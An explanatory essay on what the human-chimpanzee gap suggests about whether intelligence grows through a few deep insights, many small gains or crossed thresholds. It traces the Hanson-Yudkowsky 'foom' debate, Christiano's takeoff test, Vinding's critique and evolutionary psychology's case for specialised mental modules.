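# Many small gains or a few deep insights: what the difference between humans and chimpanzees suggests about how intelligence scales

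## The question and the background it needs

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives whose lineages split some six or seven million years ago, but chimpanzees have no writing, farming or physics. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024), in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, put the chimpanzee brain at roughly a third of the size of the human brain. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) reports few differences in kind between human brains and those of other primates. Chimpanzees are also skilled tool users. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, describe chimpanzee tool kits of about 20 types, with up to five tools used for a single job.

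The gap between humans and chimpanzees could have come from a few deep improvements in the design of the mind or from many small ones. Or the changes may have been modest, and mattered so much only because they carried our ancestors past the point where knowledge starts to accumulate from one generation to the next. Biologists and psychologists have studied this question for its own sake. People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence also use the human lineage as evidence of how far a machine's abilities might jump when its design improves a little, because it is the only lineage known to have produced science. The argument has gone on so long partly because this is a single case and evolution works very differently from engineering.

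### Ancestors, generations and gene variants

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, a population of apes that split into groups which eventually stopped interbreeding. Chimpanzees have been evolving since the split for as long as humans have, so a difference between the two today could have arisen in either lineage. A living chimpanzee is therefore only an approximation of the common ancestor.

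To date the split between humans and chimpanzees, geneticists measure how far the two species' DNA sequences have diverged and work out how many generations of copying errors would produce that difference. Converting generations to years requires the generation length, which is the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Allendorf and Ryman (2026), in *Generation Length*, give about 27 years for humans and 24.6 for chimpanzees, and they show how much the date depends on this figure. Widely accepted dates of four to six million years ago relied on generation lengths with no apparent empirical basis. A team that measured chimpanzee generations from actual parentage dated the split to seven or eight million years ago, which agrees with the fossils.

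Better sequencing has not settled when the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* (2024) gives about 7 million. The difference matters little here, because even 7 million years is short compared with the hundreds of millions of years over which animal brains have evolved. If the split was 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, each lineage has had 260,000 generations since.

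In each of those generations, parents passed on copies of their DNA with occasional errors. These errors create gene variants, versions of a stretch of DNA that some members of the population carry and others lack. Many variants make no difference to survival, and whether they spread is a matter of chance. Natural selection acts on the others, so a variant that helps its carriers leave more surviving offspring becomes more common over the generations. Some variants eventually reach fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries them.

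The obvious place to look for the genetic part of the gap is in variants that reached fixation, meaning that they spread to every member, in one species but not the other. Genetic studies of living people can detect only variants that have not reached fixation, which are the ones that make people differ from one another, so it is hard to learn about the gap from these studies. Much of the later argument depends on the fact that selection favours variants that lead to more surviving offspring, whatever their effect on tool-making or abstract thought.

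### How the gap became an argument about AI

The comparison entered AI forecasting through the blog Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from June to December 2008 about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". The posts later became a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky took the human lead over chimpanzees as a sign that better brain design can bring disproportionately large gains, while Hanson attributed the lead to culture. After a second debate, held in person in 2011, Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist side, in exchanges that Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky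 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later scored the 2008 predictions, found that the positions people remember differ somewhat from the ones the two men took.

In this dispute, architecture means the overall design of a mind or an AI system, including how it stores information, how it learns, and how its parts exchange information. Content means the knowledge, skills and routines that the system holds. Someone who learns Portuguese has gained content and kept the same architecture. Similarly, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots is an architecture, and what a chatbot has learned about Portuguese from its training text is content. The distinction is not always sharp, since a study habit that speeds up all later learning has some of the same effect as a better design.

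Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers can increase it by adding chips without changing the system's design, so increasing compute is the closest equivalent in AI to growing a bigger brain.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected this to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions built on one another for decades and no single moment counts as the start. Christiano proposed a test that could prove the gradual position wrong. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he predicts that it will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. A slow takeoff would let governments and developers try things out on weaker systems and correct their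 mistakes, whereas in a fast one they would have only the safety methods they had already prepared.

### Three views of what opened the gap

On the few-insights view, a small number of deep, general improvements in design explain most of the gain. If the same is true of AI, progress should look modest until researchers find a missing idea, and then jump. The team with the idea could leave everyone else behind, and earlier trends would give little warning. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, considers an extreme version in which intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) Researchers might then find the algorithm in one or two enormous steps. AI Impacts judges this argument weak because people have invented many simple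 things, yet large jumps in technology have been rare.

On the many-small-gains view, a large number of modest and mostly specialised improvements produced the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence. If so, AI should advance as many companies steadily build up methods and content, and no single discovery should give one of them a commanding lead. Hanson wrote in 2008 that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Progress could still be quick if enough people or machines work on the small improvements at once. This view would be less plausible if a lone project gained a large lead over the rest because of one idea.

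The threshold view holds that modest changes had large effects because they crossed a point beyond which knowledge accumulates. This produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. The view draws partly on the work of Joseph Henrich, a biological anthropologist at Harvard. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from communities sharing information across generations, and depends less on individuals' innate intelligence than most people suppose.

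The threshold view's implications for AI depend on whether another threshold lies ahead. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks the human step was a one-time gain from crossing a threshold. Humans went from having no cumulative technology or science to having some. A later, greater intelligence can add to both, perhaps a great deal, but it cannot repeat that first step.

Yudkowsky's side answers that AI may have thresholds of its own. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that one may be the point at which AI systems can build smarter AI systems. It concedes that language and science, which may have been thresholds for our ancestors, need not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some of both from the beginning. So accepting the threshold view isn't enough to predict when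 takeoff will happen or how fast it will be. A forecaster also has to name the threshold and give a reason to think AI has yet to cross it.

### Four questions that often run together

Each view makes claims about how many underlying changes there were, how large each was, whether each was general or specialised, and how abruptly the results appeared. Some of these claims could be true without the others.

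Psychologists' theories combine the answers in different ways. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) uses the label "silver bullet" for theories that attribute human intelligence to one specific adaptation, such as an instinct for grammar or for reading other people's minds. Those theories need only one change, which fits the few-insights view, but the change is a specialised one. Other researchers propose a patchwork of many specialised adaptations. Cantlon and Piantadosi reject both and argue for a general increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. Laland and Seed find no single trait that accounts for human thinking, and they explain its flexibility by the way many strong abilities reinforce one another. If they are right, a mind can be general without any single general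 improvement. Yudkowsky, whom people tend to count as a few-insights theorist, described the human advantage in 2008 as a series of design improvements, each making the next more likely.

The number of changes depends on what one counts. A psychologist would count an increase in brain capacity as one change, while a geneticist may count hundreds of variants, each with a slight effect. The size of a change also depends on what one measures, because a tiny change to DNA can have a large effect on what the animal can do.

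Judging whether a change was abrupt also requires a way to measure it. AI Impacts measures a jump in technology by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and the result depends on which quantity is measured. It points out that, for our ancestors, the returns to intelligence may have risen sharply while intelligence itself rose smoothly. Human superiority may also lie in groups that share what they know, with individual humans much less far ahead.

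The most common mistake is to infer a single big cause from an abrupt result. Suppose that 1,000 people know how to make a certain glue, and that each teaches it, on average, to 0.9 people of the next generation, so the craft is dying out. Then small changes occur, thousands of years apart: a slightly longer childhood, a slightly better memory, a little more patience with learners. Each raises the average by one per cent, so that after *n* changes it is 0.9 × 1.01ⁿ. After ten changes the average is 0.994, and 1,000 makers would dwindle to about 53 over 500 generations. An eleventh change raises it to 1.004, and the same 1,000 makers would instead grow to about 7,700. An archaeologist would find almost no glue for a long period and then a great deal of it, and might credit a single brilliant insight, even though the eleventh change was no larger than the ten before it.

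The same arithmetic applies to nuclear reactors, and Yudkowsky used one to illustrate it in 2008. In the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each uranium atom that split caused an average of 1.0006 others to split, and the reaction would have died away if that average had been 0.9994.

A threshold can also lie within a single mind. The entry on uniquely human cognition in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which an animal cannot recognise if its memory holds fewer than four items. Cantlon and Piantadosi explored this idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that generates a given sequence. For short sequences, there was generally no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Patterns became discoverable once the model could hold more than four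 or five items. The model's learner is idealised, and real animals will be messier, but the model shows how a gradual increase in memory can produce a new ability at a particular point.

Conversely, a slow result doesn't rule out a large change behind it. A big improvement can have little effect for a long time if it depends on other things that aren't yet in place. Vinding supposes that early humans had roughly the same potential as people today to learn science and mathematics. But they had nobody to learn from, and building a culture that could teach these subjects took many thousands of years.

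## What Yudkowsky and Hanson infer from the gap

Yudkowsky and Hanson agree that human and chimpanzee brains look much alike, and that humans have far surpassed chimpanzees. Yudkowsky credits the design of the human brain for this lead and Hanson credits culture, so they draw opposite lessons about AI.

### A small change with large results

Yudkowsky made his argument most compactly in his live 2011 debate with Hanson, which their book transcribes. He said that brain scans show almost exactly the same areas in chimpanzees as in people, though some are larger in people, and that he knew of perhaps one type of neuron that chimpanzees lack or have only in tiny numbers. He put the split between the lineages at five million years ago, which he thought too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Human intelligence would then be a thin addition to a design that both species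 share, or "the last layer of icing on the cake". Yet chimpanzees do no science and play almost no part in the economy, so he concluded that a small difference in architecture can determine whether a mind is able to compete at all.

He also argued that content could not explain the gap. Chimpanzees know some things that people don't, such as how to draw a branch out of an anthill so that it comes up covered in ants. If content mattered most, chimpanzees might be expected to do better than people in some branch of science where they knew more of what was relevant, but there is no such branch. This is weak evidence against Hanson, though, because Hanson meant the content people have built up over thousands of years, and chimpanzees have hardly any of it.

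A design that is nearly complete may still perform very badly. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting 90 per cent of the digits right does not connect you to 90 per cent of the person. He had made the same point in 2008 with an imaginary dialogue set before human history. A sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with early humans and should therefore be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The other speaker can't say exactly why this is wrong, but offers several possibilities. Learning in childhood might build on itself at a compounding rate, slightly better abstraction might make the search for ideas much faster, or a brain might become powerful enough to control itself.

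In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote only that the gap "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence. He was cautious partly because the time since humans and chimpanzees split was long enough for "a good deal of complex adaptation", so the gap might be the sum of many improvements that set one another off. He guessed that modelling other individuals led to modelling oneself, which made language possible, and that language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He also considered a change in motivation as a possible explanation. If our ancestors just became more curious, AI need not go through a similar jump, and it might be more capable at the earlier stages than our evolutionary history would suggest.

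The 2008 and 2011 statements about time are hard to reconcile. If five million years allowed much complex adaptation, the many-small-gains view could be right even though human and chimpanzee brains look alike on a scan. A scan shows the size and position of brain areas but little about how the neurons inside them process information. The similarity therefore limits how much evolution could have rebuilt from scratch, but nobody can use it to count the changes.

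In 2011 Yudkowsky estimated that AI researchers still needed about ten insights, and he was confident that the number was neither one nor a thousand. He used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect as his unit, and compared what a large encyclopedia of cognitive science could already explain with what it could not. He admitted that this was one of his more intuitive arguments. To support it, he argued that the instructions for building a brain must be short, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and he thought at least 90 per cent of it was junk. But the remaining 75 megabytes could still hold the text of dozens of long novels, which leaves room for ten deep principles or for many thousands of specialised ones.

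### What the growth of the brain adds

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made a separate argument based on brain size. He took the human brain to be four times as large as a chimpanzee's, though other sources give a threefold difference. He did not think size could explain the gap, and thought most of the difference was almost certainly in the brain's algorithms, the methods by which it processes information. Organs can grow quickly under strong selection, so if a human were only an enlarged *Australopithecus* (an upright-walking relative of our ancestors, with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's), evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

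The size of the brain counts against one argument for expecting AI to stall. In many problems that computers solve by brute-force search, each equal step in performance requires several times more computing power than the last. If intelligence always worked like this, AI would soon need impossible amounts of hardware. But with better algorithms, brains needed to grow only fourfold, not a hundredfold, between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI might also make large gains on computers that already exist. He conceded that this "may not sound like much". Because size and algorithms changed together, we can't tell from the record how much a fourfold increase in size would have achieved alone.

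He then drew a less obvious conclusion from the fact that the brain grew at all. In economics, the Jevons paradox occurs when people use more of a resource after learning to use it more efficiently. If light bulbs need less electricity, for example, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting.

The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. A mutation that improves its algorithms might let it do the same amount of thinking on 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps in the immune system. But if more thinking would still bring a large benefit, selection may favour a bigger brain that uses more energy than the old one. Because our ancestors' brains grew, Yudkowsky concluded that some of the improvements in their algorithms must have raised the return on brain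 tissue, measured in surviving offspring.

A small model makes the logic clearer. Let *B* be the size of the brain and *A* the efficiency of its algorithms, so that the amount of thinking is *C* = *AB*. Let *V*(*C*) be the benefit of that much thinking and *k* the cost of each unit of brain. Selection favours growth until one more unit of brain costs as much as it gives back, which happens when *A* × *V*′(*AB*) = *k*. What better algorithms do to the brain then depends on how quickly the benefit of thinking levels off:

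- If the benefit grows with the square root of thinking (*V* = 2√*C*), the best size is *B* = *A*/*k*², and doubling the efficiency doubles the brain.
- If it grows with the logarithm (*V* = ln *C*), the best size is *B* = 1/*k*, and better algorithms leave the brain as it was.
- If it approaches a ceiling (*V* = −1/*C*), the best size is *B* = 1/√(*kA*), and doubling the efficiency shrinks the brain by about 29 per cent.

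So if better algorithms made the brain grow, the benefit of thinking cannot have been levelling off quickly. But in the model, the brain could also grow for two other reasons. A richer diet would lower *k*, the burden of brain tissue, and the brain would grow even if its algorithms stayed the same. The benefit of thinking could also rise because of what other people know. A brain that can learn and remember a lot is more useful to someone whose neighbours have a lot to teach. This is close to Hanson's explanation of the gap, and it would produce the same large skulls. The growth of the brain is good evidence that thinking was beneficial, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from a better design and how much from having more to learn.

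Yudkowsky's main reservation was that the argument showed the direction of the effect but very little about its size. The difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads may have stopped the brain from growing further, although Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. The link between a bigger brain and better thinking could also be weak, as could the link between better thinking and more offspring. He mentioned the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they had met, and who had only one child. Von Neumann's scientific output was also far more than twice the average, but his brain was nowhere near twice the average size, so something other than size must have made most of that difference.

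Better algorithms and extra hardware can each make the other more valuable. Yudkowsky compared this to a company deciding whether to pay $1 million for an innovation that improves all its processes by one per cent. The innovation would be a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million and an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. He thought a feedback loop of this kind might have driven the growth of our ancestors' brains. An AI that was improving itself only slowly might enter a similar loop if someone ran it on far more compute, but he saw little prospect of quantifying the chance of this.

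### Hanson's answer: content and culture

Near the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson defined architecture as a system's most important and least modular features, and content as its small modular ones. This differs slightly from the usual distinction between a system's design and what it has learned. In 2011 he told Yudkowsky that if an improvement to the mind consisted of a million little pieces, he would call it content, even if Yudkowsky called it architecture. So their dispute was partly about terminology, but they also disagreed about whether a few of the pieces account for most of the improvement.

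Hanson thought a mind is powerful mainly because it holds a large stock of knowledge, routines and strategies. He compared it to New York, which has badly placed roads and subway lines. A planner could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's strength comes from its millions of people and the many specific things they do. Similarly, he thought, a newly built AI with a superior design would start with an almost empty stock, while the rest of the world kept adding to its own.

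If researchers found 20 deep insights and each doubled an AI's effectiveness, the AI would become about a million times more effective. Hanson thought this was still "nowhere near enough" for a single small project to overtake the rest of the world. He asked whether there was any evidence that natural selection had ever come across such a dense run of insights.

Hanson's main reason for doubting it came from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said that most of the value of tools in industry and education comes from the many specific ones, and only a little from the few general ones. The best locomotives of each period since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Citations of scientific papers follow a similar pattern in every field, including mathematics, where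 people tend to imagine that a few great ideas account for all the progress. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a first guess about intelligence, but it can't show whether intelligence is an exception, and Hanson accepted that someone might believe researchers had yet to reach the "mother lode".

Hanson also drew evidence from the work of the AI programmer Doug Lenat. According to Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky admired the architecture of Lenat's Eurisko more than that of any other AI program, but Lenat himself concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Lenat then built Cyc, which stores a very large number of facts. Cyc still did not learn quickly, which is a difficulty for Hanson's view. Hanson suggested that it might need more content or a different kind.

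Hanson attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. He said in 2019 that a human who has never had the benefit of other people's knowledge isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee. The important change was that our ancestors became able to pass on innovations and add to them. To do this, they had to watch someone closely, match that person's movements to their own, and control their hands well enough to repeat them. They also needed mouths that could produce more distinct sounds. All of these look like modest improvements on abilities that chimpanzees already have. According to the threshold view, culture brings only minor benefits until such abilities are good enough to support it.

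This account also has to explain why chimpanzees fell so far behind. When some human groups took up farming, and later industry, others copied them and shared in the gains. Chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to benefit from human culture, and useful genes do not pass from one species to another. A small initial lead could therefore grow without limit. This is one of Hanson's better arguments, because it means that we can infer little about the size of the change that opened the gap from the size of the gap today.

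Hanson also argued that whatever first changed in humans did not immediately let them support a much larger population, but increased the rate at which their numbers could grow as they found better ways to live. He inferred that any improvement in the brain must have worked mainly by helping innovations spread. This is plausible, but a general improvement in reasoning could also have left the population small at first if people took many generations to invent anything useful.

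Yudkowsky objected that no one has raised a chimpanzee to be a scientist. His example was Kanzi, an ape who as an infant picked up some human skills by watching people try to teach them to his mother. (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee, but he was a bonobo, a closely related species.) Kanzi's achievements were remarkable but fell far short of science. Hanson replied that people have domesticated very few animal species, and that chimpanzees seem clever enough for many simple jobs but won't reliably follow orders. A chimpanzee might work well for a few hours and then smash everything the following week.

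This explains why chimpanzees don't have jobs, but not why they can't do science. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said that many laboratory roles don't require much intelligence. He gave a better answer in writing a few days later, pointing out that many people can't do science at the highest level either, and that there is no reason to think they lack a piece of architecture that the best scientists have. So an animal's failure at science does not show that its brain lacks a special part. By 2019 he was willing to say that chimpanzees probably do lack something, or have too little of it, since it has proved hard to teach them human culture.

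Hanson also conceded in the interview that many unusual and unrelated things are unlikely to have happened to one species within a short time, so there was probably "one biggest thing" that caused most of the others. He thought this was cultural evolution. He could therefore agree with Yudkowsky that a single event mattered far more than the rest, while denying that it required a deep change to the brain.

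In 2011 Hanson supposed, for the sake of argument, that some change in architecture had made culture possible, and asked how many more changes like it remained to be found. He thought an AI that started in someone's basement knowing almost nothing would need a series of them to outdo the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. He said that natural selection had spent millions of years accumulating useful designs, and then one new kind of mind began to produce comparable content in hours. If another change brought a similar speedup, he argued, it would hardly matter that the AI had started with so little content.

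### What would change Hanson's mind

When AI Impacts asked Hanson what evidence could persuade him, he named two kinds. First, he would take notice if neuroscientists found a large architectural difference between human and other primate brains, or some fundamental new ability behind human thought. He saw abstraction as a possible candidate. All brains appear to be organised from the concrete to the abstract, but people can talk about abstractions in a way that other animals can't, and this might require extra structure. From what he had read, though, the human brain mostly emphasises certain parts more and has no fundamentally new arrangement.

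Hanson also explained why such a difference might be hard to see. In a typical computer program of 100,000 lines, 100 lines may account for 90 per cent of the running time. A brain runs its processes side by side, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90 per cent of its volume. Researchers could understand nearly all of the brain by volume and still know very little about how it works. Hanson meant this as a warning about neuroscience, but it also weakens his own case, because if small parts of the brain can matter so much, two brains that look alike may differ in something important.

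The second kind of evidence would come from AI. Hanson, who had worked in the field, recalled that researchers liked to present their systems as diagrams of boxes and arrows. He thought the good systems were good mostly because people had put a lot of work into them, and that the architecture made little difference. One could test this by building systems with different architectures, varying the effort put into each, and comparing the results. If a better architecture improves performance by 10 per cent, it is worth having but won't change who leads the field or when advanced AI arrives. If it improves performance by a factor of 10 or 100, the team that finds it could suddenly be far ahead.

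This test is useful because it gives numbers that could prove Hanson wrong. But the result would depend on how researchers measure performance and how much compute they use, since a design that adds 10 per cent to a small system might add much more to a large one. The test also measures only the value of architecture in AI, so a factor of 100 would make Yudkowsky's forecast more plausible but would not show that anything similar happened to our ancestors.

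### Whether the gain can happen twice

The change in our ancestors could be as important as Yudkowsky thinks and still be a poor guide to AI, if it was a one-time gain. Yudkowsky worked through this objection in a series of replies and counter-replies.

Humans are much more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better. The objection is that the more of the gap we attribute to large populations and writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. No single brain could have produced nuclear weapons, for example, which humans have and chimpanzees don't. But even if chimpanzees' brains were connected so that they could pass skills directly to one another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. If science needs both good brains and good communication, we can't divide the credit between them in fixed shares.

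Even so, a species can gain the ability to accumulate knowledge only once. Yudkowsky answered that humans might have barely crossed this threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills or make thousands of copies of their best thinker. He added that an objector could reply that the first small amount of sharing might be worth far more than everything that comes after it.

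His example involves a population of 100 million and a civilisation whose success depends on the largest amount of thinking it can combine. A simple formula fits his description. If *N* people each pass on a fraction *c* of their thinking, one project can draw on 1 + *c*(*N* − 1) people's worth of thought. That is one person's worth with no sharing, about a million people's with one per cent sharing, and about 99 million people's with 99 per cent. Going from no sharing to one per cent therefore multiplies the total by about a million, while going from one per cent to 99 multiplies it by only about 99. A thousand people who shared perfectly could combine only a thousand people's worth of thought, so they would lose to 100 million who shared one per cent.

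The result depends on how people pass on knowledge. If a discovery has to pass through ten people in turn, and each preserves half of what they received, 0.1 per cent of it survives. If each preserves 99 per cent, about 90 per cent survives. In this case, nearly all the gain comes from late improvements in sharing. Some historical evidence also supports this side. As Yudkowsky pointed out, printing only improved on an ability that people already had, yet the returns that followed it, including the Industrial Revolution, seem to have been greater than those of speech or writing.

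Another version of the objection says the threshold is generality. People can grasp ideas that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number 37. Perhaps a mind that reaches this level can understand anything, and there is nothing more to gain. The novelist Greg Egan used this idea in *Schild's Ladder*. The idea resembles the result in computer science that any computer above a very low level of complexity can imitate any other, given enough time and memory.

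Yudkowsky found this version much weaker. Some people never understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could follow written instructions that simulated every step of von Neumann's thinking and still not understand linear algebra. By the same standard, an immortal mouse would count as a general intelligence. He therefore preferred to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, and avoided calling human intelligence fully general. A mind that could invent new ways of representing any problem it met would be more general than ours.

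Yudkowsky's overall answer was that every improvement is in some sense a one-time gain. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people went on to invent other things. He was quite willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed important thresholds. He was less willing to believe that such a young species was already 99 per cent of the way past one, rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent, and he was extremely sceptical that no large thresholds lay ahead. People cannot add hardware to their brains, rewrite their own algorithms or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error, and an AI might do all three. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, takes much the same position.

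These examples show that an AI could differ from us in important ways, but not that any one difference would matter as much as going from no cumulative culture to some. Yudkowsky admitted that past growth alone could hardly confirm or refute a claim about thresholds.

Vinding uses examples from science to support his view that the human step from zero to one cannot recur. People can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a superior intelligence could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists have already discovered evolution by natural selection, and he expects later refinements in biology to be less revolutionary.

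Much of this argument's force comes from measuring each step as a ratio. A step from nothing to something is then infinitely large, so no later step can equal it. But a later step can easily be larger in absolute terms, and people have probably learned more since 1900 than their ancestors did in the whole period when culture first began to accumulate. Any new ability also starts from zero, as writing did long after language and improving technology had begun, and as the ability to copy a trained mind would.

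Vinding's stronger point is that science came long after people probably had brains capable of it. Crediting the whole difference between a modern engineer and a chimpanzee to their brains leaves out the culture that built up in between. Vinding therefore doubts that an equivalent improvement in one machine would achieve much by itself. The delay does show that a human brain alone was not enough to produce science. The change in the brain could still have been large, though, because culture could only have this effect on brains able to absorb it.

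Vinding also uses chess to question whether there is as much room above human ability as Yudkowsky supposes. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, a beginner scores about 300 and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would score around 3,600, which would put the best human much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers needed more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to progress from beating a novice to beating the world champion. He acknowledges that chess is a limited game. This seriously weakens the example, because nobody can do better at chess than play perfectly, and no similar limit is in sight for engineering or science. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that there is a lot of room above human ability. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads,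 and programmers write software with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows.

Hanson accepted in 2011 that one threshold might lie ahead. He thought people might eventually scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. The copy would be useless until it was exactly right, but then it would work as well as a person and could be duplicated many times. If computing was already cheap when the first copy worked, its makers could gain a large and sudden advantage. They would gain it by acquiring all the content of a human mind at once, and would not need to discover a deep principle of intelligence.

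## Evolutionary psychology and the case for specialised mechanisms

Hanson's picture of a mind as a large stock of specific tools has a counterpart in psychology. From the 1980s the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that the human mind consists largely of separate mechanisms, each evolved to solve one kind of problem. Psychologists call this claim massive modularity. According to Buller (2000), a critic, its supporters have in mind "hundreds or thousands" of mechanisms. If evolution builds minds by adding specialised parts, the obvious guess is that it turned an ape's mind into a human one the same way, which would favour the many-small-gains view.

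### A mechanism for each problem

In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) start from the fact that natural selection has no foresight and favours designs that helped ancestors to reproduce in situations that recurred over many generations, such as finding food, avoiding predators, choosing a mate and recognising relatives. These problems often need different solutions, and a single mechanism for all of them would be a compromise. Cosmides and Tooby therefore expect the mind to have separate mechanisms for the same reason that the body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons.

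Their clearest example is the vervet monkey, which gives different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass if there is a snake. If vervets had only one alarm call, those hearing it would not know which of these to do.

This suggests that specialised mechanisms work better. Cosmides and Tooby also make the much stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved at all. They argue that a learner has to know when it has made a mistake, but what counts as a mistake varies from one problem to another. Having sex with a sibling is a serious mistake, but helping a sibling often benefits one's own genes, so neither "avoid relatives" nor "seek out relatives" works as a general rule. Some relevant facts also take too long to observe. Nobody lives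 long enough to measure the effects of inbreeding over many generations, but selection still favours avoiding it because inbreeding lineages leave fewer descendants.

Their best-known argument is that a purely general learner would face too many possibilities, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2014), in *From computers to cultivation*, quote their illustration, in which an animal chooses among 100 actions every minute. The animal could not work out the results of every possible sequence of actions, because there are 100ⁿ sequences after *n* minutes, which is 10,000 after two minutes and a trillion after six.

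But an animal doesn't have to plan the whole sequence in advance, as Barrett and colleagues point out. It can take one step, see what happens and then choose the next. If it judges 100 possible actions each minute, it makes 600 judgements in six minutes. Its body and surroundings narrow the choice further. In one experiment, robotic rat pups that moved at random still huddled together much as real pups do, because of their shape and the space they were in.

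Barrett and colleagues also answer the point about inbreeding. People can learn from what happened to others and pass on what they learn in stories and laws. The Nuer, cattle herders in Sudan, watch closely when a couple defies the local rules on incest, and may come to accept the union if the children thrive.

Combinatorial explosion is a good argument against a learner that starts with no preferences, but few researchers propose one. A learner that takes one step at a time still needs some way to tell promising steps from bad ones. Hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people might be enough to guide it, without a separate mechanism for every problem. Cosmides and Tooby accept that the mind may contain some general mechanisms, provided that specialised ones surround and guide them. The disagreement is therefore about how much each kind contributes.

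### Tooby's iron law

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, applied the argument to machines. His law is that any program that makes a mind clever at one kind of task will make it stupid at other kinds. He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that general intelligence won't appear just because computers have enough transistors. A mind becomes broader by combining many "idiot savants", programs that work very well in one area and fail elsewhere. He advised AI developers to build more and more of these programs and connect them. He thought many remained to be invented, since evolution had tried only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

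David Wolpert and William Macready proved an extreme version of the law in 1997. They showed that no search method does better than any other when averaged over every conceivable problem. But most conceivable problems have no pattern. Real problems in many different subjects have similar patterns, and a method that exploits them can do well in all those subjects.

Tooby's forecast has held up poorly. Developers now use much the same methods to train single networks that write software, prove theorems and translate between languages, and larger networks have tended to be better at many of these tasks at once. These networks may well form specialised parts during training, so the idea of bundled specialists could still be partly right. But his argument for slow, piecemeal progress relied on engineers having to design the specialists one by one, and they have not had to.

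### Two meanings of "module"

Much of the argument about modules comes from two different uses of the word. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the stricter one in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A typical module in his sense is fast and automatic, deals with a narrow range of information, and cannot use most of what the person knows. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, illustrates the last property with an illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after you learn that they are the same length, because that knowledge does not reach the part of the mind that judges length by eye. Fodor thought that perception and parts of language work like this, but that reasoning and planning do not, because almost anything a person knows might be relevant to a decision.

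Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, defend the looser sense of modularity, which they call functional specialisation. For them, a module is any mechanism that evolved to do a particular job and handles information in a way that suits that job. It needn't be fast, automatic, sealed off from other information or confined to one place in the brain. They compare it to a search engine, which does one specialised job but has access to the whole internet. In this sense, reasoning and planning could be modular too.

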